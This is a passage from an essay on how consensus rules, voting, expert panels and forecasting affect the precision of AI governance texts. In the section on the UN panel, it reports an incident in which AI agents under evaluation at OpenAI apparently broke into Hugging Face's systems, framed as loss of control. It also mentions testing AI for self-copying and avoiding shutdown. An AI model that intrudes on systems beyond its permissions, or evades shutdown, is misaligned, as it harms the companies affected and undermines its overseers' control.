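The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two versions of the tool. In the full version, students could click on an interviewee and hear a recording of that person's reasons. In the other, they saw only how the spread of support changed with each draft. Average predicted support rose from about 50 per cent to roughly 70 to 75 per cent in both groups.

Students without the recordings reached that level with lower-quality statements, which scored an average of 0.35 out of 1, against 0.46 for the other group. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance, and most of it came from whether a statement acknowledged opposing views. Specificity hardly differed, at 1.68 with the recordings and 1.57 without them on a scale from 0 to 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.635). So the experiment doesn't show that hearing other people's reasons makes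 a text more specific.

In interviews afterwards, students without the recordings described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself" to gain support. A student with the recordings concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". These remarks come from 12 interviews, so they show that some people discovered vagueness as a tactic, but not how many used it.

The subject made a bigger difference than the version of the tool. With the recordings, students averaged about 2.0 for specificity on the minimum wage and 1.3 on hiring, and the gap was similar without the recordings. The minimum wage has an obvious number to fill in, and students knew more about it. They also all wrote about it first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. If the subject matters this much, forums on AI may do better with questions that have a natural unit, such as days to report an incident.

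The study was small, and its voters were simulated by a model whose predictions matched the interviewees' own earlier answers 82 per cent of the time. The students were maximising average support, so they could lose some interviewees altogether and still do well. Under a consensus rule, every lost vote counts against a statement, so the temptation to blur it should be stronger, but Ravi and colleagues did not test that.

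### Coglianese's six pathologies

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, has made the best-known case against basing public rules on consensus. *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* lists six pathologies that seeking consensus creates or worsens. The examples in the table apply them to a workshop on AI incidents.

| Pathology | What it might look like |
|---|---|
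| Tractability over importance | Participants write a glossary, because nobody objects to one, and leave reporting duties out |
| Imprecision | "Within 15 days" becomes "promptly" |
| Lowest common denominator | The limit becomes 90 days, which every company present already meets |
| Increased time and resources | One objector keeps sixty people for another afternoon |
| Unrealistic expectations | Campaigners assume that the ministry will adopt the agreed text unchanged |
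| Additional sources of conflict | Participants argue about who gets a seat and what "consensus" means |

As the 90-day limit shows, consensus can produce weak promises as well as vague ones.

### The Common Sense Initiative

Coglianese's main example is an experiment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1994 the agency brought together companies, state governments, environmental groups, trade unions and community groups to find "cleaner, cheaper, and smarter" ways to regulate six industries, including car making, printing and oil refining. Each industry had a subcommittee under a single council, and both levels decided by consensus.

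*Regulatory Reinvention* (1997), a GAO audit for Congress, counted three formal recommendations after almost three years. None of the three proposed the kind of change the EPA had expected. The report listed trouble agreeing on large, complex issues among the causes, along with slow data collection and the time members spent deciding how to work. Of 15 projects it reviewed, 11 had no way to measure their results.

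In *Building Sector-Based Consensus*, Coglianese and Allen (2003) blame the consensus rule more directly. They found that members who faced delays turned from more significant issues to projects they could agree on, such as training manuals and case studies. Producing such manuals avoided conflict but meant forgoing larger economic or environmental gains.

But a training manual is testable, and the initiative's rule changes were precise. According to Kerr, Greiner, Andersen, and April's *Analysis and Evaluation of the EPA Common Sense Initiative* (1999), an independent evaluation that the EPA paid for, four projects led to recommended rule revisions, all on very narrow points. One would let metal finishers store a hazardous waste for 180 days instead of 90 if they recycled it. The initiative is therefore better evidence that consensus narrows the subject than that it makes the wording vague.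 A workshop that cannot agree on a large question can do either, by choosing a smaller question or by writing a vague answer, and one that chooses a small, exact task may look more successful than it is.

#### How members understood the rule

Under the council's definition of consensus, members had only to be able to "accept or support a particular position", even if it was not their first choice. Some nevertheless treated the rule as a right of veto, and Kerr, Greiner, Andersen, and April report that without firm ground rules and good facilitation, one person could halt a group. The oil refining subcommittee spent much of its first two years discussing ground rules. The car making subcommittee never settled its procedures, and it closed in 1997 after the industry's representatives announced that they would leave.

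The council added another point at which a proposal could fail. In an earlier evaluation, members said the council blocked recommendations that subcommittees had already agreed on. If a proposal has a 33 per cent chance of consensus in each of two bodies, and they decide independently, it has an 11 per cent chance of getting through both. AI workshops create the same problem when participants must take an agreed text back to their organisations for approval.

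In October 1997 the EPA issued a paper that gave members five possible responses:

- support the proposal fully
- accept it, though it is not their first choice
- let it go forward without dissenting
- let it go forward with an alternative view on one issue
- indicate that there is no consensus

The work also sped up in the second half of the initiative, and the council eventually endorsed nearly 30 recommendations. The council kept a consensus rule throughout, which counts against blaming consensus alone for the slower first half. But members had also learned to work together, adopted deadlines and received more leadership from the EPA, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the looser reading of the rule.

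#### What the metal finishers agreed

The metal finishing subcommittee, which dealt with firms that plate and coat metal, is the best counter-example to the claim that consensus produces vague text. Its members agreed on a voluntary programme with targets for 2002, measured against 1992. Participating firms would cut toxic organic emissions by 90 per cent, toxic metal emissions by 50 per cent, water use by 50 per cent and energy use by 25 per cent. The industry pledged that 80 per cent of its firms nationwide would meet the targets, and each firm would report its figures annually through an online system. Anyone with the data could check whether the firms reached the targets, although a 1999 evaluation could not determine this.

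Under the subcommittee's draft principles of March 1995, members would try for as broad a consensus as possible, and if they failed, a member could have a minority view recorded in the meeting summary or the final recommendations. An objector therefore had an alternative to blocking a target or insisting on softer wording.

Other conditions helped. The industry had worked with regulators since 1990, the group had a trained facilitator, and senior EPA managers took part in the negotiations. Most of the firms were small and some faced new regulations, which gave them a reason to bargain. The agreement still took two years to work out.

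The same programme contains some loose wording. The trade unions fought to include a goal of reducing workers' and neighbours' exposure to pollution, but the goal has no figure. In return for the industry's promises, the EPA formally committed to "integrate" the programme into future regulations. The text defines this as being "cognizant of" the benefits the firms had achieved, considering whether they should affect new rules and, if the agency thought it appropriate, considering other regulatory options. The EPA could have met this commitment by holding a meeting. The members were exact about emissions, which firms could measure, but vague about the EPA's obligations.

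The printing subcommittee gives a real example of a trade between clauses. Printers wanted simpler and more flexible permits, and community groups wanted more say in environmental decisions. They agreed that the more a printer involved the local community, the more flexibility it would receive. The project's members held 20 meetings in 1998 alone, most lasting two days.

### The reply from negotiated rulemaking

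Defenders of consensus point to negotiated rulemaking, a more formal process in which a federal agency convenes a committee of its own staff and the companies, citizens' groups and others whom a regulation would affect. If the committee agrees on a draft, the agency usually publishes it as its proposal, and anyone may comment before it becomes final. The law defines consensus as unanimity, unless the committee unanimously chooses a lower threshold (Coglianese 1997, *Assessing Consensus*).

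Supporters of negotiated rulemaking had promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese found that negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average and ordinary ones 3.0. Challengers sued over 6 of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules (50 per cent), compared with 26 per cent of all its rules and 35 per cent of its major ones.

Philip Harter, whose 1982 article turned the idea into a workable procedure, disputed these figures. According to Freeman and Langbein's *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (2000), he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as complete. After making those corrections, Harter calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32 per cent. He also pointed out that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the participants had agreed, which suggests that the agency's departures from the deal,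 or other parts of the rule, provoked the lawsuits.

The dispute about lawsuits rests on very few cases. If challengers sued over negotiated rules at the same 35 per cent rate as over major rules, chance alone would produce lawsuits over six or more of twelve negotiated rules about one time in five. Coglianese's figures are good evidence that negotiation did not greatly reduce litigation, but weak evidence that negotiation increased it.

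Freeman and Langbein think time and lawsuits are the wrong measures anyway. They draw on a study by Langbein and Neil Kerwin, which began with interviews of more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations. On a scale from −5 to +5, the participants rated the final rule 2.1 on average, and 79 per cent gave it a positive score. Two-thirds thought they had had a major or moderate effect on the outcome. In the study's second phase, people who had negotiated rules reported more learning, better rules and more satisfaction than those in ordinary rulemaking.

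Participants named one another as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA, but some still withheld information. When people explained why information had been missing, 31 per cent of the reasons they gave were that somebody knew it and had not shared it. Smaller groups also found the process harder to afford. Among environmental groups, 42 per cent said that deciding whether to take part had been difficult, compared with 23 per cent of businesses.

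Kerwin and Langbein did not measure wording, so none of this refutes the charge of imprecision. People can be pleased with a vague text, as the Swiss residents were. Freeman and Langbein's data support the view that negotiation makes participants more willing to accept a rule, which matters for any promise that depends on goodwill.

If talks fail in a negotiated rulemaking, the agency can write the rule itself, so a company that blocks every specific clause may end up with a rule it likes less. At a workshop with no regulator behind it, a company that blocks a clause keeps its present freedom. In a rulemaking, officials also have to apply the regulation the committee drafts, so a vague word such as "promptly" creates an obvious problem for them. Coglianese describes the National Coal Policy Project of the late 1970s, which had no such process. Environmental groups and industry agreed on several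 hundred proposals, most of which never became law.

A convener could supply some of the missing pressure by asking a ministry to say in advance what it will do if participants reach no agreement. The ministry might promise to consult on a 15-day limit of its own. It would have to intend to keep that promise, and many conveners have no ministry willing to do this.

Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, found that agencies now rarely use negotiated rulemaking. They think it works best when the right negotiators are easy to identify, when they are likely to make concessions and get on with each other, and when ordinary rulemaking has stalled. A workshop on reporting AI incidents in hospitals could meet the first two conditions, but one on governing AI in general could not, because AI affects almost everyone.

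### Disagreement that produces detail

The acceptance arithmetic suggests that a legislature with more disagreement would write vaguer laws, because its members could pass only what few of them opposed. But disagreement also gives legislators a reason to want detail, since those who distrust the officials who will apply a law may try to leave them as little discretion as possible.

VanSickle-Ward examines the effect of fragmentation, the division of power among competing groups, on how specific California laws are. She also separates subjects by how much attention they attract, treating mental health coverage as high-profile and individual development accounts as low-profile. Farhang argues that, in the era of polarised and divided government, Congress wrote regulatory policy in greater detail when it relied on lawsuits and courts to supplement or replace the bureaucracy. This suggests that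 the detail of a text depends partly on who will interpret it, as well as on how much its drafters disagree.

The companies that sign a promise at an AI workshop usually interpret it too, so campaigners who distrust them have good reason to insist on dates. A consensus rule gives campaigners the power to do this, because they can veto "promptly" just as a company can veto "15 days". Suppose two of the ten participants are only 50 per cent likely to accept the vague clause, while the other eight remain at 99 per cent. Its chance of passing falls from 90 to 23 per cent. The specific clause is no more likely to pass than before, so the probable result is no text. The threat of that result may be useful to campaigners if the host has promised a closing statement.

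### Letting a specific clause pass

A supermajority rule prevents a single objector from blocking agreement. Konya and colleagues' guidelines each had between 75 and 81 per cent support, so all would pass a 75 per cent rule, only some would pass an 80 per cent rule, and none would pass a consensus rule.

McCubbins, Rodriguez and Weller, in *Cheap, Easy, or Connected*, tested the effect of the rule in groups of eight people answering maths questions. Each question had two possible answers, and everyone earned a $10 bonus if enough members chose the correct one. Groups succeeded significantly more often when they needed five correct answers than when they needed all eight. But members did not share or ask for significantly more information under the easier rule, so the gain seems to have come from needing fewer correct answers.

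These groups had a right answer to find and a shared reason to agree, so the experiment is weak evidence about policy wording. It is still a reason to doubt that changing the voting rule will bring out what participants know. Voting doesn't guarantee detail either, since the Swiss residents also voted on their proposals.

#### Voting and signing

A supermajority can outvote the people who would have to carry out the decision. If eight of the sixty participants come from AI companies, the other 52 can pass a reporting duty even if every company opposes it, since 48 votes are enough. The companies can then ignore it, so even an exactly worded clause is only a recommendation to them.

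The organiser could require support from at least half of the companies as well as 80 per cent of the room. That protects the people who would bear the duty, but it also allows five companies to block any clause they dislike. A simpler solution is for the whole room to vote on the wording and for each company then to decide whether to sign. The text becomes a commitment by the companies that sign and a recommendation to the others.

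Majority votes can also go against minorities other than companies. When environmental, community and union representatives joined the metal finishing subcommittee, they thought industry and regulators had already set the agenda and threatened to walk out. Ground rules for consensus persuaded them to stay, and Kerr, Greiner, Andersen, and April credit the environmental groups with most of the programme's measures to prevent pollution. Under a simple majority rule, the existing members might have outvoted them. Whoever chooses the participants also has more influence when votes decide the result, so the convener should publish the number of people from each sector before voting starts.

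#### Recording dissent and vote shares

Dissent is most useful when it is attached to the clause it concerns and includes the objector's alternative. The published text might read:

> Companies will report to the regulator, within 15 days, any incident that puts a person in hospital. The vote was 49 for and 8 against, with 3 abstentions. Five of the eight companies present voted against, but would accept a 40-day deadline.

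The 15-day limit remains, and a ministry considering legislation also learns what the companies object to. Under a consensus rule, the same result would probably be reported as "companies should report serious incidents promptly", with no sign that 49 people had agreed on a number. If some participants don't want their employer's vote made public, the organiser can publish the figures without naming the companies.

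A single vote on the whole text can hide weak support for individual clauses. If participants approve ten clauses together, 90 per cent support could mean that supporters liked nine and put up with the tenth. Separate votes show which clauses have real support, but they can undo a trade. Campaigners who accepted confidentiality in return for the 15-day limit might see the limit fail and confidentiality pass. The organiser should therefore put linked clauses to a single vote and say in the text that they are linked.

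Publishing vote shares has a risk of its own, which the students' experience with predicted support illustrates. If a clause with 98 per cent support looks better than one with 82 per cent, drafters will learn to write the kind that scores 98. An 80 per cent rule doesn't prevent this, because the vague clause passes too. Participants need to choose between specific versions instead of voting yes or no on whichever wording the drafter prefers. Each person could mark every deadline that they would accept:

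| Deadline for reporting | Would accept, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 6 |
| 15 days | 9 |
| 30 days | 6 |
| "Promptly" | 10 |

In this invented example, "promptly" is the only option that meets a consensus rule. Under an 80 per cent rule, the 15-day limit passes as well, and the organiser can ask the one person who rejected it to explain why. If she runs a start-up with four staff, a longer limit for small firms might win her vote without changing the limit for everyone else. The organiser can also make the choice easier by leaving "promptly" off the list.

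## Expert panels that record numbers and disagreement

An expert panel can publish each member's estimate without holding a vote. Experts who all agree that "serious AI incidents are likely to increase" may still disagree about the probability, because one may take "likely" to mean 55 per cent and another 95 per cent. Publishing both figures shows readers how far apart they are. Panels that must issue one agreed text, as the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI did, don't have this option.

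### Delphi and IDEA, round by round

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and never meet. The coordinator returns a summary, usually the median and spread of the answers, along with the experts' reasons but not their names. Each expert may then revise their answers. After a few rounds, once the answers have mostly settled, the coordinator reports the final median and spread. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a recent version in which generative AI supports the process and aims to shorten it and keep experts from dropping out.

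The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a similar method that allows open discussion and stops after two rounds of estimates. Suppose a government has adopted the workshop's 15-day reporting rule, and five experts have to estimate the chance that, by 31 December 2027, the regulator's public register will list at least ten AI incidents that put a person in hospital.

In the investigation step, each expert researches the question alone, then writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess. The extremes come first because thinking about them makes people consider reasons on both sides before they settle on a figure.

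| Expert | Lowest to highest | First best guess | Revised best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5–25% | 10% | 35% |
| Insurer | 10–40% | 20% | 30% |
| Doctor | 20–60% | 40% | 45% |
| Lawyer | 30–70% | 50% | 40% |
| Official | 60–90% | 80% | 70% |
| Mean | | 40% | 44% |

The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ. The official says her office has already had seven informal reports this year. The engineer had assumed that only AI companies could report incidents, and learns that hospitals can too. The lawyer points out that the register leaves out cases still under investigation. Nobody tries to reach agreement. The experts then estimate again in private, and the coordinator publishes the average, 44 per cent, alongside the five individual estimates.

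At the end of 2027, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the register reaches ten, the group's average forecast scores 0.31, while the five experts' individual scores average 0.33. Averaging forecasts never gives a worse score than the average of their individual scores, which is a good reason to do it. The official alone would score 0.09, but nobody knew in advance that she would be closest.

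If the register reaches ten, the revised forecast also scores better than the first one, which would have scored 0.36. If it doesn't, the first forecast scores better, with 0.16 against 0.19. A single event therefore can't show whether the discussion helped, so researchers need many questions.

### Accuracy and conformity

Now suppose the five experts learn nothing from each other, but each moves halfway towards the first median of 40 per cent because being far from the group is uncomfortable. Their estimates become 25, 30, 40, 45 and 60. The mean is still 40, but the gap between the highest and lowest halves from 70 points to 35. A reader who sees only the second round would think the evidence had brought their estimates closer together.

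Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that the Delphi method was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and concluded that its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform to the group statistics that the coordinator sends back. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, were more favourable on accuracy. Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

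Conformity alone would leave the group's average roughly where it started, so it doesn't seem to explain why panels have beaten simple averages. One explanation is that people who know little about a question change their answers more than people who know a lot. But many of the studies used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are modest evidence about AI experts.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known field test of IDEA, in which 76 people in eight groups estimated 14 future events and quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. Their estimates were scored once the results were in. Pooled judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones. The second round improved them further, partly because discussion removed ambiguities in the questions. The test did not compare IDEA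 with Delphi. Ecologists also measure the reef regularly, whereas many AI questions have no agreed measurement.

A panel can limit the damage from conformity with little extra work by publishing its first-round estimates next to the final ones. If the experts hold different facts, as in the hidden-profile experiments, discussion matters more than averaging, because averaging five uninformed guesses only produces another uninformed guess.

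### Questions that would change minds

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, generalists with proven records of accurate prediction. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of that disagreement, and in 2024 it published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned side consisted of eleven specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

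The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years or the population stays below one million. The definition may be extreme, but it kept participants from disagreeing merely because they meant different things by "catastrophe".

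The sceptics and the concerned participants read, forecast and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the debate did not cause all of this small narrowing. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

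The more useful product was a list of cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates most. In the institute's example of a fairly good crux, a concerned person puts the risk at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average of the two (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7) is 25, because she can't expect in advance to change her mind in a particular direction.

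One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement concerned events after 2030 and basic assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

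The project failed to produce agreement, but it described the disagreement much better than a joint statement that "AI may pose serious risks", which both sides could have signed on the first day. The two groups gave almost the same chance, 90 and 88 per cent, that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

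In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Their accuracy so far therefore does not show which group to trust.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute now runs a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public who answer questions monthly for three years. The 277 experts who replied to the second survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Asking the same people repeatedly shows who has changed their mind, which a one-off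 survey can't do.

In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert would need, and the record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had probably expected too little progress, and anyone could see this within weeks. If the experts had written only that capabilities would "continue to improve", the result would not have revealed this.

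The panel also shows how a precise question can lose its precision on the way to a headline. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists then estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's own members would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 per cent and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. The published heading gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". But an 80 per cent chance that it happens at all, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if so, make roughly 40 per cent. (The sum is approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people.)

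A similar mistake affected the first survey. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would later judge that a given scenario best matched the state of AI, but the institute first reported their answers as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after readers pointed out the difference. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related complaint about the fifth survey, arguing that a blog post left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, so it has an interest in how their views come across. Panels should publish the exact question next to every number.

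An average can also hide the disagreement that the method is meant to record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts, which a policymaker who reads only the median would not see.

### Two ways to write a scientific assessment

Most governments rely on assessments, in which scientists review and summarise the research on a subject, rather than on surveys of forecasts. Here too, the writers can either look for wording that everyone accepts or describe where people disagree.

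Scientists write the main reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. They use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus, but the scientists can veto changes that contradict the evidence.

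That veto lets scientists stop a government from inserting an error, but it doesn't oblige governments to keep an awkward truth. Consensus is also harder to reach among the IPCC's 195 member governments than in a workshop. By the same calculation as for the sixty participants, a sentence that each government was 99 per cent likely to accept would pass only about 14 per cent of the time. In practice, many delegations never comment on most sentences, and the scientists can reword a sentence until the objector accepts it.

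Evidence on whether this makes the summaries less specific is mixed. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with final versions and found that review and approval usually made the text longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent reports. In the plenary session, governments tended to add examples, policy relevance and nuance, but politically sensitive passages shrank. The result shows that governments add text as well as cut it, but length is a poor measure of specificity, since a sentence can grow by gaining caveats.

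The economist Robert Stavins described one of the exceptions in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that governments would approve its part of the summary only after almost 75 per cent of the text was removed, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. The headings stayed, much as they do in theme clustering. Stavins had an obvious stake in the text, but his account fits the pattern that Mach and colleagues found. Approval seems to remove detail mainly where a sentence would affect governments' bargaining positions. AI assessments contain many such sentences, for example about which countries lead or whose companies had accidents.

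A writing team of over 30 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided what to include in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments commissioned the series at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback.

| | Climate summary for policymakers | International AI Safety Report |
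|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | They approve every line | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| If a government dislikes an accurate sentence | It can hold out until the sentence changes or goes | The writers can keep the sentence |
| What governments have accepted | Each sentence of the summary | Nothing in the text |

Bengio and colleagues need nobody's approval, so they can write that there is little consensus on how fast AI will improve by 2030 and give four scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration. Their most informative passages give numbers for the disagreement. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18 per cent if AI outperforms human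 researchers on month-long projects. This is presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already higher, and it suggests that much of the superforecasters' doubt was about whether AI would become that capable.

Other passages are less precise. On jobs, the summary reports that some economists expect new work to offset losses and others expect significantly lower employment and wages, but it doesn't give the number on each side. Saying that experts disagree can be as uninformative as saying that they agree if readers can't tell whether the split is 50 to 50 or 95 to 5.

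Line-by-line approval does make a report harder for governments to dismiss. Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford University, cites work showing that the climate summaries carry a "perceived binding force" in UN negotiations, because governments are not supposed to reopen what they have approved. By contrast, a minister who dislikes the International AI Safety Report can point to its disclaimer that it does not represent the government's view.

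### A consensus of AI researchers

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI has many sources of evidence and a good summary of it in Bengio's report, but no process for forming a consensus. He wants that process to come from NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He proposes three cheap pilots: a working group that meets all year, a one-year track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and a live debate with surveys of the AI community before and after the conference.

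His examples are suitably narrow. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, and researchers could work out which tests qualify. They could also advise on thresholds, such as the one in an American executive order that required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Experts disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

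Bommasani expects some people to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that his topics depend on technical expertise and that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy. He also expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and replies that climate scientists did too and that opponents can still agree on how to measure something. His example is that experts who disagree about the size of the risks from openly released models still accept that these should be judged by "marginal" risk, the extra danger compared with existing technology.

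This second reply is weaker than it looks, because an agreement to consider marginal risk doesn't specify how much is too much. It would score 1 at best on the specificity scale. The surveys are the strongest part of the proposal, since they would show how many researchers favour each test or threshold without requiring them to agree on a single statement. They would also help with a criticism of the IPCC that Bommasani himself reports, that its search for consensus favours central estimates and can play down extreme outcomes, which are where AI experts disagree most.

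A panel's results also depend on who answers. NeurIPS relies heavily on industry for money and attendance, and Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Publishing the answers of company employees and academics separately would let readers judge whether affiliation affects the answers.

### The UN panel

Bommasani wrote before the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI and requires it to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, without prescribing policy.

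The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the report, and the disclaimer adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. This lets the panel publish without giving any member a veto, but the disclaimer doesn't list the points of disagreement. The panel is more specific about uncertainty, listing subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and on economy-wide productivity. It also observes that human oversight "is not operationalized as a measurable requirement", the same difficulty that negotiators of the Manchester Compact face.

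In September the panel issued its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The brief defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people can no longer count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts on its own. The panel does not predict a severe case, and the UN announcement gives no probabilities.

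The UN panel missed an opportunity here to use the methods above. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would. The panel could have asked its 40 members to estimate the probability of a specified, more serious incident by the end of 2028, both before and after studying the evidence, and published both sets of estimates.

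Individual estimates might also help settle a dispute about independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. If members published their estimates next to their declared interests, readers could check whether those with such ties answered differently. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Governments may treat named disagreement as a reason to ignore the panel, but they could also ignore a text that hides disagreement once a member speaks up.

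### A forecast binds nobody

The 44 per cent forecast about the hospital register has a date, a threshold and a source of evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. If the register reaches ten incidents, the experts can check their scores, but neither the ministry nor the companies will have broken a promise. The same is true of forecasts about governments. In the ninth LEAP survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Their answers didn't oblige any government to do so or to refrain.

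Forecasts can also give cover for delay, since a ministry can commission another round instead of deciding. To prevent this, someone with authority has to say in advance what they will do with the answer. At the workshop on incident reporting, the facilitator could ask the companies and the campaigners what the register would have to show by the end of 2027 for them to change their minds about the 15-day limit. If both sides name a number, the ministry can build a commitment on it:

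> If, by 31 December 2027, the register lists ten or more incidents that put a person in hospital, the ministry will publish a draft law on independent testing by 31 March 2028. If it lists fewer than three, the ministry will publish, by the same date, a proposal to extend the 15-day limit to 30 days.

The ministry can use the experts' forecast to judge how likely it is to have to act, and so start drafting the law in good time. The two sides can sign the agreement even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is, as long as they both trust the register. Companies that have to report their own incidents would have a reason to report fewer than ten, so the regulator would need hospital records to check the count.

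## Why negotiators choose loose wording, and the case for it

In the workshops and assemblies described so far, most of the detail was lost by accident. Negotiators, by contrast, often keep a word because they know it is vague. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, which means leaving wording open so that parties who disagree can all sign.

At the invented workshop, the campaigners want companies to publish reports of serious incidents, and the companies want to report them in confidence. Both could sign "companies will share information about serious incidents with the appropriate parties". The campaigners take "appropriate parties" to mean the public, the companies take it to mean the regulator, and each side knows how the other reads it. They sign because each expects to win the argument later, or because both need a result this week.

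The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, is a well-known example from outside AI. Unionist parties wanted the IRA to give up its weapons, but Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, would not promise this on the IRA's behalf. So the parties agreed to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years. The IRA missed the deadline, and disputes over its weapons repeatedly disrupted the new power-sharing government. In September 2005, an independent commission reported that the IRA had disposed of its arms.

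The drafters were vague only about who was responsible. The agreement still had a date, and the commission was already in place to check compliance. Many AI declarations don't specify who must act, by when, or who will check.

### Who gains

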